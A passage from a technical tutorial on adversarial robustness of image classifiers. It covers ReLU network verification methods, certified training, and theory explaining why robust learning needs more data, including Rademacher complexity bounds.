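A typical classifier of this period is linear apart from its ReLUs. If the whole network were linear, the verifier could settle the question with a linear program, which minimises a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. A ReLU is linear in each of its two states. When its input is positive, it is on and passes the input through unchanged. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. Once the verifier has fixed every ReLU as on or off, the network is linear on the corresponding region of inputs and a linear program can check it, but n ReLUs have 2ⁿ on/off patterns.

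A network with two ReLUs is small enough to check by hand. Let

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 0.5), with x between −1 and 1

and suppose the property to prove is y ≤ 0.1. Of the four patterns, one is impossible, because x cannot be positive while x + 0.5 is negative. If x is below −0.5, both ReLUs are off and y = 0. Between −0.5 and 0 only the second is on, and y = −(x + 0.5), which is never positive. Above 0 both are on and y = x − (x + 0.5) = −0.5. The true maximum is therefore 0, and the property holds. With 300 ReLUs there would be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns, so a useful verifier has to rule out most of them without looking at each.

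### What NP-completeness does and does not imply

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, gave a proof that finding a violating input is NP-complete. This means that a proposed answer is quick to check, but a method that always found one quickly would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The proof starts from one of these, 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃:

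1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

The result for a clause is 1 if any of its terms is true and 0 otherwise. A network that adds the results for n clauses outputs n exactly when every clause is true, so deciding whether it can output n solves the 3-SAT problem.

A network's inputs are real numbers, so the proof also has to exclude values such as 0.5. Katz and colleagues added a component to do this, but it fails because it outputs 0 when x is 0.5, and their constraint allows 0. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired this step and another gap in the proof, and showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

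The theorem concerns the worst case over all networks and properties. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, every complete verifier will be slow on some networks. A particular trained network may still be easy to verify, and the theorem does not restrict verifiers that may leave a question undecided. Sälzer and Lange showed that verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit.

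In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) studied networks with a fixed number of inputs and layers. They proved that, under a standard assumption, a verifier can do little better in the worst case than enumerate all the linear pieces of such a network. Enumeration takes polynomial time, but for a network with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units, the polynomial is of the order of 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹.

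Soltanalian (2026) showed in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that, under another standard assumption, no exact verifier has polynomial expected running time for every starting network, even after small random changes to all the weights. The hardness therefore does not always depend on exact coincidences among the weights, which a little noise would destroy. An adversary still designs the starting networks, however, and Soltanalian notes that the theorem does not show typical trained networks to be hard. Their difficulty has to be tested by experiment.

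### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues built Reluplex, a verifier that extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex starts with values that violate some constraints and fixes the violations one at a time. Reluplex gives each ReLU separate input and output variables, and temporarily allows the output variable to differ from the ReLU of the input variable.

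The team's worked example asks for an x between 0 and 1 that makes the output of a network computing ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) at least 0.5. All values start at 0. Reluplex raises the network's output to 0.5, and raises the first ReLU's output to match. That ReLU's input is still 0, so Reluplex raises the input to 0.5 as well, and then x. The second ReLU's input becomes −0.5, and its output is already correct at 0. Reluplex has found an answer without splitting any ReLU into separate on and off cases. It splits a ReLU only after repairing it five times. Each split narrows the possible values of other units, and splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to determine whether each of the rest was on or off.

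The team tested Reluplex on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system originally used a lookup table of more than 2 GB, a worrying size for certified aircraft hardware, and 45 networks could replace it in under 3 MB. The networks each have 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers, whereas previous verifiers had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden units. Each network takes the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two speeds as inputs, and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

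General-purpose solvers did badly on these networks. Given eight simple test questions and four hours for each, the best of the five solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, none in more than 93 seconds. It then took on ten properties that mattered for the system:

- For 42 networks, it proved that they never advise "clear of conflict" in a set of situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. This took about 11 minutes per network.
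- For 41 networks, it proved a limit on the "clear of conflict" score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. This took four and a half days in total, and Reluplex ran out of time on four more networks.
- For one network, it found an input where the advice was inconsistent with the lookup table. Simulations had also shown this error, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining.

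Reluplex could also prove that small changes to an input would not alter the advice. Larger changes took much longer to verify. For one input, a proof took 6 seconds when each input value could change by 0.01, and about four hours when it could change by 0.1. The ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, whereas even MNIST's small images have 784, so these results were a poor guide to image classifiers. Xiao and colleagues later found Reluplex infeasible on a small MNIST network.

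Other verifiers were soon faster than Reluplex on ACAS Xu, the test case it was introduced with. On one property, Reluplex took 23,213 seconds, the verifier introduced in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) took 217, and its successor in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) took 21. By 2024, verifiers were proving ACAS Xu properties in seconds, as the results in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) show.

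### Interval bounds and the triangle relaxation

Much of the improvement in verifiers came from better bounds on each ReLU's input. Suppose the verifier has computed bounds l and u on a ReLU's input z that hold for every network input in X. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU always outputs z, and if u ≤ 0, it always outputs 0. In both cases the ReLU is called stable, and the verifier doesn't need to split on it. If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is called unstable.

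Interval arithmetic is the cheapest way to get these bounds. It works forward through the network, one layer at a time. To find the largest value a unit can receive, it pairs each positive weight with the upper bound of the unit before it and each negative weight with the lower bound:

u_next = W⁺u + W⁻l + b and l_next = W⁺l + W⁻u + b

Here l and u bound the outputs of the previous layer, b is the bias, W⁺ is the weight matrix with its negative entries set to zero, and W⁻ is the matrix with its positive entries set to zero.

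In the two-ReLU example, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and ReLU(x + 0.5) lies between 0 and 1.5. The interval bound is therefore y ≤ 1 − 0 = 1, while the true maximum is 0. The bound is loose because it ignores that both terms depend on the same x. To reach 1, x would have to be 1 in the first term and at most −0.5 in the second.

Ehlers (2017) kept that connection in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*. For an unstable ReLU with output r, he replaced r = max(z, 0) with three linear inequalities:

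r ≥ 0, r ≥ z and r ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

These enclose a triangle on a graph of r against z. Its two lower sides are the ReLU, and its upper side is the straight line joining the ReLU's values at l and u. The triangle is the smallest convex region containing every true input-output pair, and a linear program can handle it.

For the first ReLU in the example, l = −1 and u = 1, so its output is at most (x + 1)/2. The second ReLU's output is at least 0 and at least x + 0.5. Together these give

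y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − max(0, x + 0.5)

The right-hand side is largest at x = −0.5, where it equals 0.25. This bound is four times tighter than the interval bound but still does not prove y ≤ 0.1.

Splitting on the sign of x completes the proof. If x ≤ 0, the first ReLU is off, so y cannot be positive. If x ≥ 0, both ReLUs are on and y = −0.5. This single split avoids examining all four on/off patterns. The linear relaxation still matters after the split, because intervals alone would give only y ≤ 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 when x ≥ 0.

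Ehlers's verifier, Planet, fixes ReLUs as on or off one by one and uses a linear relaxation of the network to rule out partial patterns that cannot lead to a violation. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) described both Planet and Reluplex as forms of branch and bound. Later verifiers ran branch and bound on GPUs to handle larger networks.

### Wong and Kolter's convex outer bound

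A verifier can also use the relaxation without any splitting and leave some cases undecided. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) does this by replacing every unstable ReLU with its triangle, which gives a convex set containing every output an attacker could produce. If the correct logit exceeds each wrong one throughout this larger set, the image is certainly safe.

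Checking this exactly would require solving a linear program for each image and each wrong class, with a variable for every unit in the network. Wong and Kolter avoided this by using duality. Every linear minimisation problem has a dual maximisation problem, and any feasible solution to the dual, even if it is not optimal, gives a valid lower bound on the original minimum. They could therefore choose a feasible solution by formula.

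Their solution in effect replaces each unstable ReLU with a line of slope u/(u − l), which makes the network linear. A single backward pass, much like the one that computes gradients in ordinary training, gives the weights w of this linear network. The margin between the correct logit and a wrong one is then at least

w·x + b̃ − ε‖w‖₁ − Σ |lⱼsⱼ|

where b̃ collects the biases. The sum covers the unstable ReLUs that reduce the margin when they rise, and sⱼ is the weight that the backward pass assigns to the input of ReLU j. The first three terms are the exact worst case for a linear classifier. The last is the price of the relaxation, and it disappears if every ReLU is stable.

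In the two-ReLU example, the slopes are 0.5 and 0.75, and the same calculation gives y ≤ 0.375, which is looser than the full linear program's bound of 0.25. Any slope from 0 to 1 is valid for the lower side of a triangle, and changing the second slope to 0.5 recovers the 0.25 bound. Later verifiers such as CROWN therefore select slopes more carefully.

Because this bound is differentiable, it can serve as a training objective. Wong and Kolter put the worst-case margins into the usual loss, which gives an upper bound on the loss under any allowed attack, and minimised that by gradient descent. With a small convolutional network on MNIST at ε = 0.1, they obtained these error rates:

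| Training | Unperturbed | PGD | Provable upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| On the convex bound | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |

The best previous guarantee, from a method limited to two-layer networks, was an error of at most 35%. The new guarantee depended on the training method, since the same bound gave no guarantee for the ordinarily trained network. This training reduced accuracy only slightly on MNIST but more on other datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format, the error on unperturbed images rose from 9.36% to 21.73%.

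Training took about five hours and used between a hundred and a thousand times as much computation as ordinary training. Most of the computation was for the bounds l and u on the hidden layers, which need a pass through the network for every input pixel and every unstable ReLU. Wong and Kolter considered the method "completely infeasible" for ImageNet without further approximations, and thought exact solvers had even worse prospects.

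### The mixed-integer encoding

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) showed in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* that exact solvers could go further than this. A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng and colleagues gave each unstable ReLU a variable a, equal to 1 when the ReLU is on and 0 when it is off, and wrote

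r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ u·a, r ≤ z − l(1 − a), with a equal to 0 or 1

If a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force r = z. If a = 0, the first and third force r = 0, so the encoding is exact. If the solver lets a take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints become Ehlers's triangle. Solvers first allow these fractional values to get a bound, then split into the cases a = 0 and a = 1 where they need to.

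Earlier mixed-integer verifiers used cruder bounds. Many replaced l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of their absolute values. When Tjeng and colleagues made this change to their own verifier, the average time per MNIST image rose from 3.5 seconds to about 4,600. They also computed l and u only for the allowed perturbations of each image. Computing the bounds for all possible images instead raised the average time to 58 seconds. They used slow, precise methods only where interval arithmetic had left a ReLU unstable.

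The verifier was about 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change that makes an MNIST network choose a given wrong class. The Reluplex times came from another team's paper, so the comparison is rough, but hardware differences are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

For an MNIST network trained with Wong and Kolter's method, Tjeng and colleagues determined whether each test image could be misclassified under a perturbation of up to ε = 0.1. The true worst-case error was 4.38%, the first such figure determined exactly for an MNIST classifier. PGD had found errors on 4.11% of images, and the convex bound had guaranteed an error of at most 5.82%. PGD was less reliable on networks trained for larger perturbations. At ε = 0.4 it found errors on 39.22% of images, while the true figure was 48.98%.

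The total number of ReLUs turned out to be a poor guide to the time needed. These are four of the MNIST networks at ε = 0.1:

| Network | ReLUs | Unstable, on average | Mean time per image | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, trained on the convex bound | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s | 4.38% |
| Small convolutional, trained on PGD examples | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s | 4.21–7.21% |
| Large convolutional, trained on the convex bound | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s | 2.73–2.74% |
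| Fully connected, trained on PGD examples | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s | 9.74% |

The PGD-trained convolutional network took almost 40 times as long to verify as the network with the same design trained on the convex bound. The number of unstable ReLUs also explains how the team could verify a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 units at ε = 8/255, reaching the time limit on only 0.31% of images. However, that network misclassified 73% of unperturbed images, so it was not much use.

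These proofs, like those from Reluplex, apply to a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but computers round. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that rounding in Reluplex meant its answers were not strictly guaranteed. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* reported that a rounding bug made Reluplex return false counterexamples for two safe networks. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that an attacker can exploit such errors, using Tjeng and colleagues' verifier as a test case.

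### Training networks that are easy to verify

Exact solvers are too slow to use during training, because each pass over the data would require solving an integer program for every image. Xiao and colleagues instead changed training so that exact verification of the trained network would be faster.

The first step, setting many weights to zero, left fewer variables in each of the solver's constraints. For an adversarially trained MNIST network at ε = 0.1, the average solving time fell from 2,970 seconds to 12. Removing ReLUs that were nearly always on or nearly always off across the training images reduced it further, to 6.4 seconds. These changes lowered accuracy on unperturbed images by only 0.2 points.

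The remaining delay came from unstable ReLUs. A ReLU is stable when its bounds l and u have the same sign, so that their product is positive. Xiao and colleagues added a penalty for each ReLU that varies smoothly with this product:

−tanh(1 + u·l)

The penalty approaches 1 when the ReLU is clearly unstable and −1 when it is clearly stable. Its gradient can push the bounds l and u towards the same side of zero. To compute these bounds quickly during training, the team used interval arithmetic and improved it by cancelling terms when earlier ReLUs are always on. The same cancellation turns the bound of 0.5 into the exact value of −0.5 in the x ≥ 0 half of the two-ReLU example. In the third layer of the team's MNIST networks, plain interval arithmetic overestimated the number of unstable ReLUs by 128.5%, and the improved version by less than 37%.

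A strong penalty left an MNIST network with 16% as many unstable ReLUs and made it 65 times faster to verify, but lowered its accuracy by 1 point. A weaker penalty gave most of the benefit with a smaller loss of accuracy. It reduced the average solving time at ε = 0.1 from 6.4 seconds to 0.49, and raised the share of images that the verifier could prove safe within two minutes from 91.58% to 94.33%.

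On CIFAR-10 the penalty had a more mixed effect. At ε = 8/255, it raised the share of images proved robust from 7.09% to 20.27%, but accuracy fell from 50.69% to 40.45% on unperturbed images and from 31.28% to 26.78% under PGD. The proved share rose mainly because the verifier finished in time on more images. At ε = 2/255, the penalty raised that share by only 0.4 percentage points.

Larger networks remained difficult to verify. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, a larger network withstood PGD on 93.25% of images, but the verifier could prove only 59.60% safe, compared with 80.68% for the smaller network. Training directly on a provable bound already gave better results on CIFAR-10. Xiao and colleagues list another team's network trained this way, with 35.20% certified accuracy on 500 images at a slightly smaller ε. They also cite later work that trained with interval bounds and then used an exact verifier.

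## Why robust models need more data: the first bounds, 2018–2020

Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 failed mainly on images the network had not seen. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) describes a PGD-trained network that classified about 96% of attacked training images correctly, but only 47% of attacked test images. This difference of 49 percentage points is the robust generalisation gap. The optimisation had worked, and the network was evidently large enough to resist the attack on nearly every training image. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reports the same pattern in a network that classified 87% of unperturbed test images correctly, so most of the failure appeared only under attack. The gap was small on MNIST.

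In the spring of 2018, theorists suggested that CIFAR-10 might have too few images for robust learning, or that accuracy and robustness might require different classifiers, in which case more images would not be enough to achieve both.

### A problem where robustness takes √d times the data

Schmidt and colleagues studied an artificial problem with two classes and d features. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

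x = yθ + σg

where θ is an unknown vector of length √d and g is independent Gaussian noise in every feature. The noise level σ is a small constant times d^(1/4). A typical entry of θ has size 1, so when d is large the noise drowns the signal in any single feature, but all the features together still identify the class.

One labelled example (x, y) is enough for ordinary accuracy. The learner sets w = yx and classifies new inputs by the sign of w·x, which gives an error of at most 1% with high probability. For robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations of a fixed size ε, the learner needs to average yx over about ε²√d examples.

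The worst-case margin from the linear case, y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁, explains the difference. Let d = 10,000 and σ = 5, and let every entry of θ be 1 or −1. After one example, each entry of w is the correct ±1 plus noise with standard deviation 5. The margin on a new input averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so it is almost always positive. But the noise raises ‖w‖₁ to about 40,700, so an attacker with ε = 0.25 can subtract about 10,200, more than the average margin. Averaging four examples halves the noise in w, so the attacker can subtract only about 5,400, and the classifier resists the attack on more than 99% of inputs.

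Averaging n examples leaves noise of size σ/√n in each entry of w, so the attacker can remove roughly εdσ/√n from a margin of d. The margin stays positive only if n exceeds about ε²σ², which is proportional to ε²√d.

A cleverer learner could not do much better. Schmidt and colleagues proved that every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2, essentially chance, if

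n ≤ c·ε²√d / log d

for some constant c. After n examples, even an ideal learner remains uncertain about θ. Given what it knows, new positive inputs follow a Gaussian distribution centred on some vector v, and new negative inputs follow the same distribution centred on −v. If no entry of v is larger than ε, the attacker can subtract v from every positive input and add v to every negative one. The two classes then look identical, and any classifier is wrong half the time. The entries of v have a typical size of √(n/(σ² + n)), and the largest of them is bigger by a factor of about √(2 log d), which leads to the threshold above.

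The proof holds for any learner, whatever its model or computing power. It assumes that θ comes from a spherical Gaussian distribution, that the learner knows nothing more about θ, and that the noise is at the level where one example is just enough for ordinary accuracy. The √d factor also depends on ε staying fixed as d grows. If ε is below d^(−1/4)/4, one example is enough for robustness too.

The amount of data needed also depends on the noise. In Schmidt and colleagues' other model, every feature is exactly 1 or −1 and matches its class slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need about √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor. But a classifier that first rounds each feature to the nearer of 1 and −1 undoes any perturbation with ε < 1 and needs only one example. MNIST resembles this model because most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white. Adding a fixed thresholding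 layer to an MNIST network greatly reduced the number of training images it needed for robustness, but thresholding made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

The team also trained networks on subsets of real datasets. On SVHN, which contains more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, accuracy on unperturbed images levelled off well before robust accuracy did as the training set grew. This supports the claim that robust learning needs more data, but it does not show that the requirement grows as √d for photographs. Schmidt and colleagues suggested that CIFAR-10 might be too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly. Others later tested this by adding real and synthetic images.

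### When accuracy and robustness need different classifiers

The tutorial's example of one strong feature and many weak ones comes from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), which proved that no amount of data removes the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. The strong feature equals the label y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features follows a Gaussian distribution with mean ηy and variance 1. If d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature gives the right label 51% of the time, but their average is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker with ε = 0.06 can shift every weak feature's mean from ηy to −ηy, which makes the average almost always wrong.

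Combining the two kinds of feature does not help. Suppose a classifier is 99% accurate on unperturbed inputs. The strong feature is wrong on 5% of inputs, and the classifier must follow the weak features on at least four-fifths of those inputs to reach that accuracy. An attacker then shifts the weak features to the opposite class on the 95% of inputs where the strong feature is right. The classifier cannot tell these from inputs whose strong feature is wrong, so it follows the weak features at least four-fifths of the time and misclassifies them. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 19%, whereas a classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

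In experiments, adversarial training improved accuracy on unperturbed images when the training set was small, especially on MNIST, and reduced it when the network trained on the full dataset. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) found a related pattern in 18 ImageNet models, where smaller perturbations could fool the more accurate ones. These observations fit the theorem but do not show that photographs contain many weak, useful features.

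### The relabelling experiment

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for such features directly. They defined a feature as any function f of the input that returns a number, scaled to have mean zero. It is useful if E[y·f(x)] is positive, which means that it correlates with the label. It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive after the attacker has done its worst:

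E[ min over δ ∈ Δ of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second condition. In the example above, the attack changes each weak feature's correlation from 0.03 to −0.03.

The experiment used training images whose labels looked wrong to a person:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
2. Add a small perturbation that makes an ordinarily trained network classify the image as a cat.
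3. Label the perturbed image "cat", although it still looks like a dog.
4. Train a new network on a full set of these images and test it on the original, correctly labelled test set.

If perturbations were meaningless noise, the new network would learn nothing that helped on ordinary images. These were the results:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
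| Perturbed, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new class fixed for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the more convincing evidence. If every dog in the training set is labelled "cat", a network that relied on the visible animal would classify every dog in the test set as a cat. A network can score well only by using something in the perturbations that also occurs in unaltered photographs of cats. In a later talk, Mądry reported 78% accuracy for a version with only dogs and cats.

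Ilyas and colleagues also did the reverse, constructing training images that kept only the features used by an adversarially trained network. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way became fairly robust without seeing any adversarial examples. When they repeated this with the features of an ordinary network, the new network had almost no robustness.

Not all adversarial examples arise from useful features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that could not teach a new network to classify ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one set of weights. Gabriel Goh found that robust features account for a small part of the accuracy when the new class is random. They cannot explain the accuracy when the new class is fixed, because relying on them would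 then lead to the wrong class.

The experiment therefore strongly supports one premise of Tsipras and colleagues, that real images contain predictive features an attacker can reverse. It may also explain why robust learning needs more data. As Mądry pointed out, a robust model has fewer features to learn from. But the experiment does not establish that robust models must be less accurate. Ilyas and colleagues themselves describe data for which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, although ordinary training finds a fragile one.

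### Are real classes far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that the trade-off comes from current training methods and is not inherent in image data. They measured the ℓ∞ distance between each training image and the nearest one from a different class. The smallest distances, after they had set aside a handful of duplicate and very noisy images, were much larger than the usual ε:

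| Dataset | Usual ε | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| ImageNet subset | 0.005 | 0.180 |

If all possible images from different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is perfect under perturbations smaller than r. Such a perturbation leaves an image less than r from its own class and more than r from any other.

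Yang and colleagues concluded that Tsipras and colleagues' theorem does not describe real images. In the theorem, the classes overlap because Gaussian features are unbounded, and the attacker can move the mean of one class's weak features onto the other's.

These distances are weaker evidence than they look because, as Yang and colleagues note, they were measured on finite datasets, while the theorem concerns every image that could occur. In high dimensions, samples can be far apart even when the underlying classes overlap. In the example with 10,000 weak features, two inputs from opposite classes usually differ by more than 5 in at least one feature, nearly a hundred times the attacker's ε of 0.06, yet no classifier for that problem is both highly accurate and robust. Constructing the perfect classifier also requires knowing the full extent of each class. If it is built from only a training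 set, it becomes a nearest-neighbour rule, which the theorem does not guarantee will classify new images correctly.

Their measurements of trained networks are more informative. On CIFAR-10, the robust generalisation gap was 50 points with adversarial training and 43 points with TRADES, a related method that penalises changes in the network's output within the perturbation set. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, reduced the TRADES gap to 26 points and raised robust test accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3%. With standard adversarial training, dropout narrowed the gap by 6 points but did not improve robust test accuracy. Some of the gap therefore depends on the training method. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also traced the difficulty to learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stressed the amount of training data.

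### Rademacher complexity

The theorems so far concern particular distributions. A generalisation bound limits how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training set, whatever the distribution. The VC dimension, a common measure of a model's capacity, does not help explain the robust gap, because for linear classifiers it is no larger with an attacker than without one. Yin and colleagues instead used Rademacher complexity, which can give tighter bounds because it accounts for the size of the weights and the data.

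Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can fit random noise. Take n data points z₁ to zₙ and toss a fair coin for each, so that sᵢ is 1 or −1. For a class H of functions, the complexity is

R(H) = E[ max over h ∈ H of (1/n) Σ sᵢh(zᵢ) ]

where the average is over the coin tosses. If H contains only one function, its complexity is 0, because the random signs cancel out on average. If H can produce every pattern of 1s and −1s on the n points, its complexity is 1.

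Now let H contain the loss functions of all the models a learner might choose, with losses between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − τ, every one of these models satisfies

true risk ≤ training risk + 2R(H) + 3√(log(2/τ)/(2n))

The proof uses coin tosses to compare the training set with an imaginary second sample of n points. The true risk is the expected average loss on that second sample, so it is enough to bound the difference between the two samples' average losses. Swapping a point with its counterpart in the other sample changes the sign of one term in this difference but not the probabilities, so we can decide each swap by a coin toss. Each sample contributes one R(H) to the bound. The last term covers the chance of an unrepresentative training set. For 50,000 images and τ = 0.01 it is 0.022, so the size of the bound depends mainly on R(H).

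The bound applies to any loss with values between 0 and 1, including the worst-case loss under attack. Using it to bound the robust risk therefore requires the complexity of the worst-case losses.

### The extra term for linear classifiers

For linear classifiers, a short calculation gives this complexity. Consider all classifiers w·x with ‖w‖_p ≤ W, where ‖w‖_p is (Σ|wⱼ|^p)^(1/p). The worst-case margin is y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁, so the complexity of the worst-case margins is

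(1/n) E[ max over w of ( Σ sᵢyᵢ(w·xᵢ) − ε‖w‖₁ Σ sᵢ ) ]

Maximising the two parts separately can only increase the result. The first part gives the ordinary complexity, because sᵢyᵢ is just another fair coin toss. The second part is positive only when the tosses add up to a negative number, which they do by at most √n/2 on average. The total is therefore at most

ordinary complexity + ε·(largest ‖w‖₁)/(2√n)

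If the learner requires ‖w‖_p ≤ W, the largest possible ‖w‖₁ is W·d^(1 − 1/p). This is W when p = 1 and W√d when p = 2, where the learner can reach it by setting all d weights to W/√d. The attacker thus adds a term proportional to ε to the complexity, with a dimension factor that disappears only when p = 1. If the loss changes at most L times as fast as the margin, multiplying this complexity by L bounds the complexity of the worst-case losses.

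Yin and colleagues proved this result up to a constant factor, and proved a matching lower bound. The complexity under attack is never smaller than the ordinary complexity, and for p > 1 the dimension factor is unavoidable. In experiments with linear classifiers on 1,000 MNIST images, an ℓ1 penalty on the weights reduced the robust generalisation gap, and the gap grew with the input dimension.

Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, extended the analysis to attackers limited by any ℓr norm. The extra term becomes

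εW·max(1, d^(1 − 1/r − 1/p)) / (2√n)

which is free of the dimension exactly when 1/r + 1/p ≥ 1. An ℓ2 penalty on the weights is therefore enough against an ℓ2 attacker, but an ℓ∞ attacker calls for an ℓ1 penalty.

For photographs, however, the extra term is small. With p = 2, the ordinary complexity is roughly W/√n times the ℓ2 length of a typical image, which also grows as √d. If a typical pixel value is 0.5, the length is 0.5√d, while an attacker with ε = 8/255 adds about 0.016√d. This increases the complexity by a few per cent, too little to explain a gap of 49 points. Khim and Loh (2018), in *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation*, independently derived similar linear bounds and concluded more cautiously that perturbations have "somewhat limited effects" on generalisation. The dimension factor matters more for sparse data, where most features are zero but the attacker may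 change them all.

### Surrogates for neural networks

Against a linear classifier, the best attack reduces every image's margin by ε‖w‖₁, so the calculation could separate the attack from the data. In a network, the best perturbation depends on the image and all the weights together. Standard proofs bound a network's complexity by removing one layer at a time, but that doesn't work here because the attacker minimises the margin produced by all the layers together.

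Yin and colleagues could still prove a lower bound. For networks whose layers can together stretch an input by a factor of at most r, according to the usual product of spectral norms, the complexity under an ℓ∞ attack is at least a constant times

r·( ‖X‖_F/n + ε√(d/n) )

where ‖X‖_F is the square root of the sum of all squared pixel values in the training set. Ordinary upper bounds for similar networks depend on the dimension only logarithmically, apart from the size of the data. For photographs, the term with ε is again much smaller than the term beside it.

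To get an upper bound on the robust risk, both teams replaced the worst-case loss with a surrogate, a larger loss that is easier to analyse. The bound is the average surrogate loss on the training set plus the surrogate's complexity.

Khim and Loh let the attacker choose a separate perturbation for every path from the input to the output. With one hidden layer, for example, the attacker may raise a pixel for one hidden unit and lower the same pixel for another. No real attacker can do this, so the surrogate loss is at least as large as the true one. For ReLU networks it is equivalent to the interval bounds that early verifiers used. The complexity under an ℓ∞ attack is at most

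A·(F·R + B·ε)·(√(2D log 2) + 1)/√n

where D is the number of hidden layers, R is the largest ℓ2 length of a training image, F is the Frobenius norm of the first layer (the square root of the sum of its squared weights), and B is the largest ℓ1 norm of any first-layer unit's weights. A is the product of the later layers' norms, each measured by the largest ℓ1 norm of a unit's incoming weights. The input dimension does not appear explicitly, but it can still enter through B.

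Yin and colleagues used a surrogate from earlier work on certified defences. It uses a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem over matrices, to limit how far the attacker can reduce the margin. Their bound has no explicit dimension factors if the absolute values of the first-layer weights have a bounded sum, which again favours an ℓ1 penalty. It covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer, whereas Khim and Loh's bound applies to any depth and to other activation functions.

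A surrogate bound is informative only if the surrogate loss on the training set is small. For a PGD-trained network, such as the tutorial's MNIST example, this loss can be close to its maximum even when attacks almost always fail. These bounds therefore give little information about the networks whose generalisation gap had prompted the research.

Awasthi and colleagues avoided surrogates and bounded the complexity of the true worst-case loss for networks with one hidden layer. Let W limit the ℓ1 norm of each hidden unit's weights, and Λ that of the output weights. For k ReLU hidden units, an ℓ∞ attacker and pixel values between 0 and 1, the complexity is at most

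WΛ·(1 + ε)·(1 + √(d(k + 1) log 36))/√n

This bound applies to PGD-trained networks, but the factor √(dk) makes it very loose. For a network with only 100 hidden units, trained on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images of 3,072 pixel values each, it comes to about 4.9WΛ. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is useless unless the weights are tiny.

To remove this factor, Awasthi and colleagues looked at the pattern of hidden units that are on, off or exactly at zero under the attacker's best perturbation of each training image. They replaced √(dk) with a quantity that depends on the number of distinct patterns and may be much smaller. Under further assumptions, they bounded the number of patterns by a power of k that does not depend on d. This version excludes ℓ∞ attackers, the usual case in experiments, and still covers only one hidden layer. Later theorists approached the problem through learnability,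 algorithmic stability and PAC-Bayes bounds.

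## Making adversarial training cheaper, 2019–2026

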